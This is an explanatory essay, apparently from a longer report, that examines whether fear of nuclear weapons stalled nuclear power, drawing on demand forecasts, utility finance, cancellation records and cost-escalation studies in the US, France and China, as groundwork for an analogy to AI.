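# Does fear of catastrophic misuse hold back useful technology? Nuclear power and its lessons for AI

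## How nuclear power grew and stalled, and what it would mean for fear to be the cause

Nuclear power stations make electricity from the heat that uranium atoms release when they split. They supplied about 9 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, without burning coal or gas. In the United States, utilities ordered many reactors from the mid-1960s to the early 1970s, and the number of working plants more than tripled during the 1970s, but new orders had stopped by the end of that decade. Construction slowed in many other countries later in the century. People who think fear of catastrophe holds back useful technology often cite this case first, and it now comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that if fear of the bomb deprived the world of cheap, clean power, fear of what terrorists might do with AI could deprive it of something as valuable. The comparison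 assumes that fear of the bomb stalled nuclear power, but reactor building may have stalled for reasons that had little to do with fear, or because of fears that had little to do with the bomb.

### One technology, two uses

A dual-use technology has valuable civilian uses, but people can also use it to cause serious harm. Nuclear energy is the standard example because power stations and bombs rely on the same physics and some of the same factories.

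In nuclear fission, a neutron hits an atom of uranium-235 and splits it, releasing heat and more neutrons, which split more atoms. A reactor keeps this chain of fissions steady for months, while a bomb lets it multiply until the material blows apart, in about a millionth of a second.

Natural uranium is only 0.7 percent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, so enrichment plants raise the share. With some rearrangement, the machines that reach 4 percent can also reach the 90 percent or so that weapon designers want. Getting to 4 percent takes about two-thirds of the work of getting to 90 percent.

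Plutonium offers another route. While a reactor runs, some of its uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant can dissolve the used fuel and separate out the plutonium, which can then go into new reactor fuel or a warhead. The N-Reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, produced both electricity and weapons material until 1987, as the historian Daniel Pope recounts in *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*.

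Civilian reactors also have military origins. The first full-scale American nuclear power plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, grew out of a reactor that Westinghouse had begun developing to power an aircraft carrier, according to Department of Energy historians Holl, Anders and Buck (1986) in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*.

### Who builds, buys and licenses a reactor

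In a power reactor, a chain reaction produces heat, which makes steam that drives a turbine and generator. From the steam onwards, a nuclear plant works much like a coal plant. Nearly all American reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry the heat away.

In the United States, several bodies share the decision to build a nuclear plant. An electric utility, often a private company with a regional monopoly, forecasts how much electricity its customers will need and chooses a plant. It buys the reactor from a manufacturer (in the boom years, General Electric and Westinghouse were the two largest), hires engineering firms to build the rest and borrows much of the money. A state public utility commission decides what the utility may charge, which determines whether it gets its money back. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, reviews the plant for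 safety and issues the licence. *U.S. nuclear industry*, from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), puts the NRC's review at up to five years and construction at five years or more. It gives the licence term as 40 years, which the NRC can extend twice, by 20 years each time.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power, which critics saw as a conflict of interest. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave its licensing work to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

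Holl and colleagues cite a description of the American nuclear policy debate as having seven sides: utilities, safety regulators, critics, the public, suppliers, investors and state commissions. American projects could fail at many more points than French ones, because in France one agency designed the reactors and one nationalised utility ran them.

### From Atoms for Peace to the last orders

On 8 December 1953, in a speech known as Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that countries place nuclear material in an international pool for peaceful use. He hoped to shrink the stocks available for weapons and start a power industry at the same time. He also understood that other countries would eventually master the technology on their own, so sharing it early, on American terms, looked better than waiting for America's lead to disappear. The Atomic Energy Act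 of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors, and in 1957 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna to promote civilian uses and guard against military ones.

Utilities were slow to take up the offer. In 1962 six large nuclear plants were running in the United States, and none could compete on cost. Then, in December 1963, the Jersey Central utility announced that General Electric would build it a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, at a fixed price, adjusted only for inflation. Such plants were called "turnkey" because the buyer only had to turn the key and open the door. Utilities bought eight more on similar terms. Pope calls these plants loss leaders because the manufacturers expected no profit on them and counted on the orders that would follow.

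Within four years of the Oyster Creek announcement, utilities had ordered 75 plants, the later ones without a guaranteed price. By 1967 they were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, when the largest in operation produced 255. Orders dipped at the end of the 1960s and surged again in the early 1970s. Reactors supplied 1.4 percent of American electricity in 1970 and 11 percent in 1980. In 1973 President Nixon predicted that they would supply half by 2000.

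U.S. utilities kept ordering reactors until 1978, but they eventually cancelled every order placed after 1973, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power*. In all, they cancelled about 120 reactors, by the count in the *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development*, as growth in electricity demand slowed and building costs climbed. Federal regulators granted 23 construction permits in 1974 and two in 1979, the last of the century. Nobody ordered a reactor in the United States from 1979 until the 2000s. Builders did not start work on any new reactor between 1977 and 2013, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*.

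The stall was a halt in new construction. Utilities finished the plants they had not cancelled, and most of those still run. In March 2026 the United States had 94 operating reactors at 54 plants, more than any other country. They averaged about 44 years old and had supplied 17 percent of the country's electricity in 2025. The newest two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, entered service in 2023 and 2024. Palisades, a closed plant in Michigan, may become a third addition. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reported that it had loaded its fuel by 30 November 2026 but had not yet restarted.

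*World Nuclear Power Reactors & Uranium Requirements*, from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, lists 443 operable reactors. The IAEA counts 415 in operation, according to GRS, a German reactor-safety organisation, and the independent World Nuclear Industry Status Report counts 404, according to the news site RenewEconomy. Much of the gap consists of idle reactors; the Association includes all 33 in Japan, many of which have not run since 2011. It also lists 79 reactors under construction, 38 of them in China. Reactors worldwide generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026).

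### Four different fears

"Fear of nuclear power" covers at least four fears, which are about different events and have led to different rules. *Nuclear Energy Policy* (Holt, 2012), a briefing for the US Congress, lists plant safety, radioactive waste, weapons proliferation and terrorist attack as separate issues.

Deliberate misuse means setting out to do harm, for instance by sabotaging a reactor or stealing plutonium. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC issued a series of orders that greatly raised security requirements for plants.

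Nuclear accidents can happen without anyone intending harm. In 1962 New York City's utility applied to build a large reactor in Queens, and residents and politicians organised against it. David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, testified against the plant and, according to Pope, said he would never live in Queens once it was running. The utility withdrew its application within a year. Half a century later, after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, the NRC wrote new safety requirements, separate from its security orders, according to *Nuclear Energy Overview of Congressional Issues* (2021).

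Radiation and waste worry people even when a plant runs perfectly, because its waste stays dangerous for thousands of years. In the early 1970s the AEC had to give up a plan to bury such waste in Kansas salt mines, partly for technical reasons and partly because local citizens and officials fought it.

The fear about the spread of weapons is that a government may buy reactors and fuel technology for electricity, then use what it learns, or the plutonium it makes, to build a bomb. India's nuclear test in 1974 strengthened this fear, which led President Carter to defer commercial reprocessing in 1977.

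Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to cause mass harm. For nuclear power, the relevant fears are of deliberate misuse and the spread of weapons, not of meltdowns or buried waste. If a town rejects a reactor because residents fear a meltdown, fear has stopped the reactor, but the case is not evidence about fear of misuse. The four fears are hard to separate in practice, because a protester at a plant gate may hold all of them at once, and horror of the bomb may be why a leak is so frightening.

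### When fear costs more than it saves

Fear suppresses a technology when beneficial use falls below the level it would have reached without that fear. Suppression is not necessarily a mistake. A sensible rule against selling plutonium to strangers suppresses some trade in plutonium, and few people mind. The complaint that fear has done damage is a stronger one, and "distortion" will serve as the word for it: suppression whose lost benefits exceed the expected harm it prevents. Distortion occurs when

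B > Δp × H

where B is the lost benefit, Δp is the fall in the probability of the harm that the fear brought about, and H is the size of the harm, in the same units as B.

In an invented example, a country would have built 100 reactors, but fear of misuse leads it to build 80. Each missing reactor would have been worth $1 billion more to society over its life than whatever replaced it, so B is $20 billion. The feared catastrophe would cost $2 trillion, and the restrictions cut its probability over the same period from 3 percent to 1 percent. They therefore prevent an expected harm of 0.02 × $2,000 billion, or $40 billion. Fear has suppressed 20 reactors, but the harm prevented is twice the benefit lost. If the same restrictions cut the probability only to 2.5 percent, they prevent 0.005 × $2,000 billion, or $10 billion, at a cost of $20 billion, which is distortion. The restrictions break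 even if they cut the probability by one percentage point.

These numbers are harder to pin down in real cases. B has to be net of the substitute, since customers whose utility cancels a reactor still get electricity, perhaps from a dirtier coal plant. Δp is even harder to estimate, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen, and it might even be negative. Donald Hodel, President Reagan's energy secretary, argued that a weak American nuclear industry would leave the country with less influence over international controls on nuclear material. If he is right, holding the industry back at home could raise the risk of weapons spreading abroad, in which case the restrictions would forfeit B and also make catastrophe more likely.

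B also depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the fear. Suppose electricity demand had also slumped in the invented country with the weaker restrictions, so that it would have built only 85 reactors even without the fear. Fear then accounts for five missing reactors instead of 20, and B drops to $5 billion. The restrictions still prevent $10 billion of expected harm, so they now pass, although neither they nor the danger has changed.

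Early forecasts are a poor baseline for judging how far nuclear power fell short. Nixon forecast that reactors would supply half of all electricity, and in 1962 the AEC estimated that they could supply as much as two-thirds by 2000, though it called that estimate optimistic. The shortfall looks enormous against these figures, but planners at the time assumed that electricity use would keep doubling every decade. France, which got 68 percent of its electricity from reactors in 2025, is also a poor baseline because it had few fossil fuels and a state that planned the whole programme centrally.

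One cause can also act through another. Pope describes a spiral in which public opposition led to more regulation, regulation raised costs and delayed projects, and the delays and higher costs increased opposition. Even if high costs stalled nuclear power, one still has to ask what raised them and which fear, if any, lay behind that. People may also oppose the same project for different reasons. In 1983 the Senate cut off funding for the Clinch River breeder, a reactor meant to produce more plutonium than it consumed. Conservatives thought it would never pay for itself, and liberals worried about the spread of weapons. To blame the liberals' fear, one would have to show that the conservatives could not have ended the project alone.

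Writers on the stall have offered six main explanations. Some of the sorting is old: in the 1980s Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, or OTA, was already examining demand, cost, regulation and public acceptance as separate influences. In the terms their supporters would use, the six are:

- Electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had forecast, and they could neither use nor finance all the plants they had ordered.
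- Reactors became so expensive to build that other ways of generating power were the better buy.
- Licensing and safety rules multiplied, often while plants were half built, and added years and money to each project.
- The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima turned voters, regulators and investors against new plants.
- The public carried its horror of nuclear weapons over to nuclear power stations.
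- Governments restricted nuclear fuel technology and exports to keep the bomb from new states, and civilian power suffered for it.

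## Slower electricity demand and the difficulty of paying for plants

Weak demand, together with the shortage of money that came with it, is the only one of the six explanations that does not depend on fear.

### Forecasts that followed the trend

American electricity use grew by 7.1 percent a year from 1960 to 1972, according to OTA's *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984). Most utilities forecast demand by extending this trend, without accounting for electricity prices or the state of the economy. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, reported in *Electricity Planning* (1980) that few state regulators could check these forecasts.

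The oil embargo of 1973 broke the trend. Utilities' fuel costs almost doubled in 1974, electricity prices rose and the economy went into recession. Electricity use had grown by 8 percent in 1973 but fell slightly in 1974, according to the Federal Energy Administration's *National Energy Outlook* (1976). From 1973 to 1982 growth averaged 2.6 percent a year, a rate at which demand doubles in 27 years instead of ten.

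Suppose a utility had a peak demand of 10,000 megawatts in 1973 and planned for growth of 7 percent a year. It would have expected a peak of about 19,700 megawatts ten years later. At 2.6 percent a year, the peak would have reached only about 12,900 megawatts, a difference equal to the output of nearly seven large reactors.

Forecasters took years to accept that demand was growing more slowly. In 1971 utilities in the Southeast expected peak demand to grow by 10.8 percent a year, and in 1981 they expected 2.8 percent, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). Meanwhile the plants they had already started kept coming into service. The reserve margin, the percentage by which capacity exceeds peak demand, rose from about 21 percent in 1973 to about 33 percent in 1982. Utilities usually aim for 20 percent. If the 100 reactors that utilities cancelled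 from 1972 to 1982 had been running by then, the margin would have been roughly 60 percent.

A utility with spare capacity may still want a reactor if it is burning expensive fuel. Oil and gas plants made more than a fifth of American electricity in 1981, and the Energy Information Administration thought that many of the cancelled reactors could have paid for themselves by replacing those plants. Slow growth meant that utilities could meet demand without the reactors, but their finances help explain why they did not build them anyway to save on fuel.

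Demand also depended partly on what power plants cost. Electricity prices rose about 4 percent a year faster than inflation from 1970 to 1982, after two decades of decline, and customers responded by using less. Fuel and new plants each accounted for a large part of the increase. Anything that made reactors more expensive, including safety rules, would therefore have slowed demand a little.

### Years of spending before any revenue

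A utility pays for a reactor long before the reactor earns anything. Large power projects that utilities began in 1967 took five years, but by mid-1974 such projects were taking nine. State commissions usually let a utility charge customers for a plant only once it was running. Until then, the utility added its financing costs to the plant's eventual price and reported them as income, although it had received no cash. This paper income made up 31 percent of utilities' reported income in 1974, according to the *National Energy Outlook*.

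Utilities had to pay contractors in cash, so they borrowed money and sold new shares. Privately owned utilities raised 30 percent of their capital from outside sources in 1965 and 53 percent in 1980. Over the same period, the average yield on their new A-rated bonds rose from 4.7 percent to 13.4 percent.

Regulators made new plants even harder to pay for. They set electricity prices from a utility's past costs, which kept prices a little too high while costs were falling. Once costs began to rise, each price increase came too late. As a result, the average utility's shares sold for about 70 percent of the book value of its assets by 1980, down from 230 percent in 1965. At that price, a company that wants to raise $100 has to sell shares backed by about $143 of its assets, so paying for a new plant this way makes the existing shareholders poorer. The Energy Information Administration concluded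 that managers had a strong incentive to build as little as they could.

Cancelling a plant stopped the spending and let the utility recover some of its money. Most commissions let the utility charge customers for what it had spent over several years, commonly ten, without a return on the unpaid balance. The utility also deducted the loss from its taxable income. As a result, shareholders bore about a third of the loss or less, and customers and taxpayers bore the rest.

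### What a four-year delay costs

OTA gives figures for a hypothetical reactor that takes 12 years to build instead of eight. It assumes an overnight cost of $1 billion, which is what the plant would cost if it were finished at once, without interest. It also assumes that general inflation is 7 percent a year, the price of nuclear labour and parts rises by 9 percent a year, and the utility borrows at 12 percent.

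The plant costs $2.23 billion if it is finished in eight years and $3.33 billion if it takes 12. Much of the $1.1 billion difference is general inflation. Dividing each figure by the rise in prices (1.72 over eight years, 2.25 over 12) gives $1.30 billion and $1.48 billion in constant dollars, so the delay adds about $180 million, or 14 percent, in real terms. This increase comes from interest that accumulates for longer and from parts and labour whose prices rise faster than inflation. A utility whose own prices lag behind inflation still has to raise the full $3.33 billion.

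Stopping construction late is especially expensive. A utility that has borrowed $3 billion at 12 percent owes about $1 million a day in interest while the site stands idle, and some utilities paid more, according to GAO's *What Can Be Done to Revive the Nuclear Option?* (1989).

Even a finished plant that was a good buy could be hard to pay for. In another example from OTA, a $2 billion reactor replaces an old oil plant while fuel prices rise by 9 percent a year. In the first year customers pay $471 million for the reactor and save $263 million on fuel, so their bills rise by $208 million. The annual saving exceeds the charge from the fifth year, and by the eighth customers have saved more in total than they have paid. Over 30 years they save about $5 billion and pay $3.1 billion, both discounted to present value. But many state commissioners served terms of only four or five years, and they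 would have had to defend the first year's increase. Some refused to let utilities charge customers the full cost of completed reactors.

Georgia Power's Vogtle plant ran into most of these troubles. The company planned four reactors there in 1971. In September 1974, short of money and expecting less demand, it cancelled two and stopped work on the others until 1977. The first of these started up in 1987. By 1989 the company put the cost of the pair at almost $9 billion and blamed new regulatory requirements for $2.2 billion of it. The state commission refused to let the company recover almost $1 billion, which the commission blamed on poor construction management.

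### Orders and cancellations, year by year

The Energy Information Administration counted a plant as cancelled only if a utility had ordered its reactor system, because announcing a plant or applying for a permit committed the utility to very little.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
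| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |

When the accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, happened on 28 March 1979, orders for new reactors had been close to zero for four years, and utilities had cancelled 38 reactors in that time. In *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, finished more than a year before the accident, Montgomery and Quirk (1978) asked whether the collapse in orders was temporary or permanent. The accident may have deepened the decline or prevented a recovery, but it cannot have started the decline.

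Utilities had not started building any of the 60 reactors they cancelled before 1980, so expensive changes to half-built plants cannot have been the direct reason for those cancellations. Utilities could, however, see how much such changes were costing others.

The dates do not rule out other kinds of fear. Regulators had been adding safety requirements since the early 1970s, and in 1976 California barred new plants until questions about fuel reprocessing and waste disposal were settled.

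### The reasons utilities gave

The Energy Information Administration took the reasons for cancellation from state commission decisions for the larger losses that a commission had already ruled on, and asked the utilities about the rest. Most reactors were cancelled for more than one reason, so the counts for the 100 reactors add up to 175.

| Reason | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower forecast growth in demand | 52 |
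| Difficulty raising money | 44 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 38 |
| Loss of cost advantage over alternatives | 18 |
| State refused to certify the plant | 6 |
| Other | 17 |

Utilities blamed finance alone for five cancellations and regulation alone for none. Independent evidence also shows that demand forecasts and utility finances collapsed when the utilities said they had, so it is hard to argue that demand and money were just excuses.

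The counts don't measure how much each reason mattered. A utility that cited both slow demand and regulation might have built the plant if either had been different, or cancelled it even if both had been. One cause can also act through another, so a utility that ran out of money because licensing took three years longer could truthfully report only the shortage of money. Utilities also had a financial reason to blame an unforeseen slump in demand rather than bad management, because commissions let them recover only what they had spent prudently.

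Regulators' stated reasons need the same caution. Wisconsin's commission said it refused to certify the Tyrone reactor because demand was too low. In the same opinion, two of the three commissioners ordered a study of a coal plant for the site, about as large as the main owner's share of the reactor. Critics alleged that the real reason was bias against nuclear power.

No utility or commission in the study named sabotage or the spread of weapons as a reason. The closest case is California's law, which contributed to the loss of four reactors, according to claims the study reports. President Carter deferred reprocessing to slow the spread of weapons, and that decision may have made the law's conditions harder to meet.

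Other surveys produced similar lists. In 1975 the Federal Energy Administration questioned 72 utilities about 230 generating units, coal as well as nuclear. Its head, Zarb (1975), in *Statement of Frank G. Zarb*, told a Senate subcommittee that the delays came mainly from financing, uncertain demand and regulatory processes. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) gave five causes for power plants of all kinds:

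- Demand had grown much more slowly since 1974.
- Utilities had difficulty financing construction.
- Regulation was uncoordinated, complex and slow.
- The acceptability and future of nuclear power were in doubt.
- Builders lacked materials and skilled workers, and productivity was low.

The only item on GAO's list that comes close to public fear is doubt about nuclear power's acceptability. GAO published the list 20 months after Three Mile Island. Zarb's list, from four years before the accident, has no similar item.

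Slow demand was enough to stop reactor projects at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility that could raise money easily. Its case is the closest to a test of demand alone. GAO testified that each of TVA's demand forecasts from 1979 to 1981 was generally lower than the one before. In May 1979 TVA postponed four reactors because it expected to need less power, and in 1982 it cancelled four, after spending about $1.9 billion on them.

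### Why coal plants fared better

Slower demand hurt coal plants too, but counts of the cancellations differ. According to OTA, utilities cancelled over 100 nuclear units from 1972 to 1983, more than twice the number of coal units. The Energy Information Administration counted 100 cancelled reactors up to 1982 and 39 cancelled units burning any fossil fuel. Because the reactors were larger, the cancelled nuclear capacity was nearly five times the fossil capacity. GAO, whose count runs to 1988, found nearly as many cancelled coal and oil plants (about 90) as nuclear ones (just over 100).

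The plants that utilities still planned to build are better evidence than these totals. In the early 1980s, utilities intended to finish 43,000 megawatts of coal plants between 1988 and 1991 but only 11,000 megawatts of nuclear plants, and OTA expected them to cancel much of the nuclear capacity. A slump in demand reduces the need for every kind of plant but gives utilities no reason to prefer coal.

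Some of that preference can be explained without fear. A coal plant took about five years to build and a reactor often took ten, so a utility ordering a reactor had to rely on a forecast that reached twice as far ahead. Reactors also cost 30 to 100 percent more to build, and their final price was harder to predict. A utility that was short of money and unsure about the future would naturally drop the slower, more expensive project.

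Reactors that received construction permits between 1971 and 1974 took about 120 months on average, and those that utilities had deliberately delayed took only about ten months longer than the others. Most of the difference between nuclear and coal schedules therefore has some other cause. After inflation, the cost of a new reactor rose more than fivefold between plants finished in 1971 and those due in the 1980s, while the cost of a coal plant roughly tripled. Falling demand cannot account for that difference. Fear may have contributed to it, because safety rules could have made reactors slower and more expensive to build.

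## Why nuclear plants became so expensive to build

Safety rules are only one possible reason reactor costs rose so much faster than coal plant costs. Poor management, constantly changing designs or the difficulty of the work might also explain it, and fear could have caused only some of these.

### What the cost figures include

Most studies compare plants by overnight cost per kilowatt of capacity, which reflects the cost of engineering and construction but leaves out interest. Interest made up about 65 percent of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1970s, up from about 35 percent for plants begun a decade earlier.

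Overnight cost has two parts. Direct costs cover the materials, equipment and labour for the physical plant, including the reactor, turbine, pipes and buildings. Indirect costs cover work that supports construction, such as engineering design, purchasing, supervision, temporary site buildings and testing. For example, a welder's wages are a direct cost, while the salary of the engineer who checks the weld drawing is an indirect cost.

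### Costs that rose with experience

Manufacturers usually get cheaper at making something as they make more of it. Economists describe this with a simple curve:

C = C₁ × x^(−b)

Here x is the total amount built so far, C₁ is the cost of the first unit, C is the cost of the latest one, and b measures how fast the cost falls. Each time x doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2^(−b). The learning rate is the percentage saved with each doubling, or 100 × (1 − 2^(−b)). The Generation IV International Forum, a group of governments that develops future reactors, assumes a rate of 6 percent once builders have installed 8,000 megawatts of a design. At that rate, three doublings cut the cost by about 17 percent.

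In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues fitted a learning curve to the overnight costs of 107 American plants and got a learning rate of −115 percent. The rate is negative because costs rose. Each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, the cost per kilowatt was multiplied by 2.15. At that rate, three doublings make a plant about ten times as expensive. Researchers call this pattern negative learning.

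The curve does not show that experience caused the increase. American capacity grew steadily over the same years in which reactors got bigger, wages rose and regulators wrote new rules, and the fitted rate includes the effects of all these changes. Because an industry average might hide designs that got cheaper, the researchers also looked separately at the four standard reactor designs of which American utilities had installed more than 8,000 megawatts. Costs rose for all four. In three cases the first plant was the cheapest of its kind, and in the fourth it was among the cheapest. Plants with the same reactor model still differed in other ways, so nobody in the United States really tested what happens when a builder repeats an identical plant many times.

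### Where the extra money went

The same team then used a Department of Energy database to look for the source of the increase. The database lists the costs of one model plant, with a Westinghouse reactor, in 1976 and 1987, split into 61 accounts. The team calculated each account's share of the total increase. Nearly all the accounts rose, so no single component was responsible. But indirect costs made up 72 percent of the increase, chiefly engineering work at head offices, supervision on site, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes.

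The reactor in the model had not changed, so why did it need so much more engineering and supervision? In 1988 United Engineers & Constructors, the firm that compiled the database, gave a long list of reasons:

- Safety regulations, codes and standards multiplied, and owners and designers reacted to them.
- Workers redid work because parts clashed on site, requirements changed or engineers had not finished the drawings in time.
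- Quality-assurance rules were inflexible, and analyses had to be extremely precise.
- Managers were preoccupied with inspections and with reviews of whether they had spent money prudently.
- All of this lowered workers' morale.

Most items on this list involve regulation, but the firm did not put a number on any of them. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) links most of the rise in capital cost over those years to "accountability type requirements". These include regulatory reviews and inspections, but also design review and project control, which any large project needs.

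Labour also became less productive. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the amount of steel and concrete workers installed per hour fell by about 14 percent across the American construction industry over the decades they studied. In nuclear construction it fell five to six times as fast, with the steepest drop between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident. Safety rules explain only part of the decline. Craft workers interviewed at the time were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked materials or tools, worked in overcrowded areas or had to wait for other crews. A survey at six plants attributed 27 percent of unproductive time to missing materials and tools, a supply management failure that has little to do with safety.

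### One building in detail

To separate these causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues built a detailed cost model of the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around the reactor that keeps radioactive material in during an accident and protects against outside impacts. They chose this building because it is the largest safety structure in a plant and has a simple shape, so they could take its dimensions from published drawings.

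Between 1976 and 1987 the containment building's design did not change, but its cost rose because workers installed about 40 percent less steel and 50 percent less concrete per hour. Between 1987 and 2017 design changes raised the cost. Westinghouse's newer AP1000 reactor relies on natural air flow to cool the containment in an emergency, which leaves operators with less to do. The air has to pass between the steel shell and the concrete around it, so each layer must stand on its own. Engineers made the steel five times as thick, and this added more to the cost than any other change.

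The researchers then assigned these changes to broader causes. They attributed about 30 percent of the increase from 1976 to 2017 to inspectors and other on-site safety staff slowing construction, and about another 30 percent to research and development, including the redesign. They attributed the remaining 40 percent to what they call "worsening despite doing", in which lower morale, poor organisation and other problems made workers slower even as they gained experience.

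The 30 percent figure covers only the direct cost of the containment building, so it doesn't show how much safety rules added to the cost of a whole plant. That direct cost was only 3 to 4 percent of the plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, and the model leaves out indirect costs, which made up most of the rise for the plant as a whole. The split also depends on judgement. No data set records why a crew worked slowly, so the researchers used engineering knowledge and published papers to divide the fall in productivity among all three causes. They acknowledge that safety also influenced the other two categories. The AP1000's cooling system is a safety feature, and strict rules may have helped to lower morale. The true share could therefore be well above 30 percent, but it is unlikely to be close to 100 because not every cost in those categories comes from safety.

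### Who causes overruns, and who gets paid for them

Two American plants of the same size, finished in the same year under the same regulator, could cost very different amounts. The 1988 database includes a typical 1,144-megawatt plant entering service in 1987, which had an overnight cost of $2.53 billion and took 98 months to build. A version based on the few best-managed plants had an overnight cost of $1.46 billion and took 72 months. Rules that applied equally to both cannot explain this gap, although a rule change would have hurt a half-built plant more than one that was nearly finished.

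Forsyth and colleagues modelled the causes of the overrun, which came to $1.31 billion with interest at 4 percent a year. Redone work accounted for 48 percent of it, slow work for 30 percent, extra interest for 18 percent and late deliveries for 4 percent. They then estimated which parties caused the overrun and which received the money the utility paid for it.

| Party | Share of overrun caused (%) | Share of overrun received (%) |
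|---|---|---|
| Design and management team | 40.6 | 38.2 |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1 | 30.7 |
| Nuclear regulator | 22.2 | 0 |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2 | 12.9 |
| Creditors | 0 | 18.2 |

The two columns differ because one party's mistake creates paid work for others. If the designer sends a supplier a faulty drawing, the utility pays the designer to correct it, the supplier for idle factory time, the subcontractors for waiting and the bank for a longer loan. Contractors who are paid their costs plus a fixed percentage lose no money from the mistake. Under a fixed price, the subcontractors in the model would lose about $61 million through other parties' errors and would have good reason to sue. This account fits an earlier finding by the Energy Information Administration that overnight costs were 35 percent lower when a utility managed construction itself.

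The regulator's 22 percent share of the blame depends on Forsyth and colleagues' decision to blame the NRC for all the rework that resulted from unfinished designs, since it often ordered design changes during those years. A utility that started building before its engineers had finished the drawings would deserve some of that blame. The other shares also depend on the researchers' judgments. When they rated the subcontractors' skill as medium instead of medium-high, the subcontractors' share rose from 26 to 38 percent.

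### What happened in other countries

Opponents of nuclear power had little influence in France. Demonstrations grew between 1975 and 1977 but did not change government policy, and safety regulation was stable. The national utility, EDF, ordered reactors in large batches of the same design. Even so, Grubler (2009) concluded in *An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program 1970–2000* that the last French reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the first, after adjusting for inflation.

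EDF had not published the cost of each reactor, so Grubler estimated it by spreading EDF's total construction spending in each year over the reactors then being built. He tried 24 combinations of data and assumptions, and costs rose by between 3 and 4.2 times. Average construction time doubled, from 63 months for the first series to 126 for the last. He attributed most of the cost increase to EDF's move to larger reactors, its replacement of a proven American design with French versions, and a final series that was entirely new. Later reactors were safer, but he thought safety had never been the main reason for the changes and had probably added little to the cost. The journal version, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010), presents France as a case of negative learning, in which costs rise with experience.

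In 2012 France's national audit office published the actual construction costs. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) compared them with Grubler's estimates and found that his were about right for the early reactors but too high for the later ones. It calculated that costs rose by 3.8 percent a year on the official figures and 9 percent on Grubler's. It also found that costs tended to fall as EDF repeated the same type of reactor, and that reactors with better safety records had cost more. Safety may therefore have played a larger part in raising French costs than Grubler believed.

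Research cited by Eash-Gates and colleagues found that construction costs in Japan were stable from 1980 to 2011, and credited supportive national policies, among other things. South Korea reported that its costs fell. It imported large, proven reactors instead of starting with small experimental ones, and a single company designs, builds, owns and runs its plants.

China has built more reactors than any other country in the past two decades. In *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) collected Chinese construction costs from public sources and found that they had halved by the early 2000s and stayed largely stable afterwards. Between the 1960s and the 2000s, they found, costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least twofold in France. They attribute China's results mainly to its gradual replacement of imported parts with domestic ones,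 some of which cost half as much. Chinese builders started with simple components and civil engineering, moved on to reactor cores between 2005 and 2010, and built about 30 reactors to two domestic designs. The state also provided cheap loans, stable electricity prices and steady regulation. Most plants took five to six years to build.

China added advanced safety features after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and its costs stayed roughly level. This suggests that safety requirements don't have to make costs spiral when a builder can plan for them and spread the expense over many similar plants. But few people outside China have been able to audit its figures, and exchange rates and inflation make comparisons between countries approximate.

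Liu and colleagues later corrected the French part of their chart. They had plotted Flamanville 3, the newest French reactor, at $4 per watt, the lowest published estimate, and the "more than" sign was missing from the printed version. In 2025 the French audit office put the reactor's overnight cost above $10 per watt. The correction does not change China's figures, but it makes the recent French increase much steeper than the chart showed.

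### Do costs always rise?

Researchers disagree about whether rising costs are inherent to nuclear technology. If they are, fear isn't needed to explain why reactors became too expensive. If some countries have avoided rising costs, the increases elsewhere need another explanation, and regulation driven by fear is one candidate.

Grubler thought the French case suggested that the technology itself makes costs rise. Reactors are large and complex, and builders assemble each one mostly on site, so making them bigger or changing the design creates problems that outweigh what builders have learned. A 2007 study of American reactors by Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman had also found rising costs. Solar panels became cheaper because factories make millions of identical ones.

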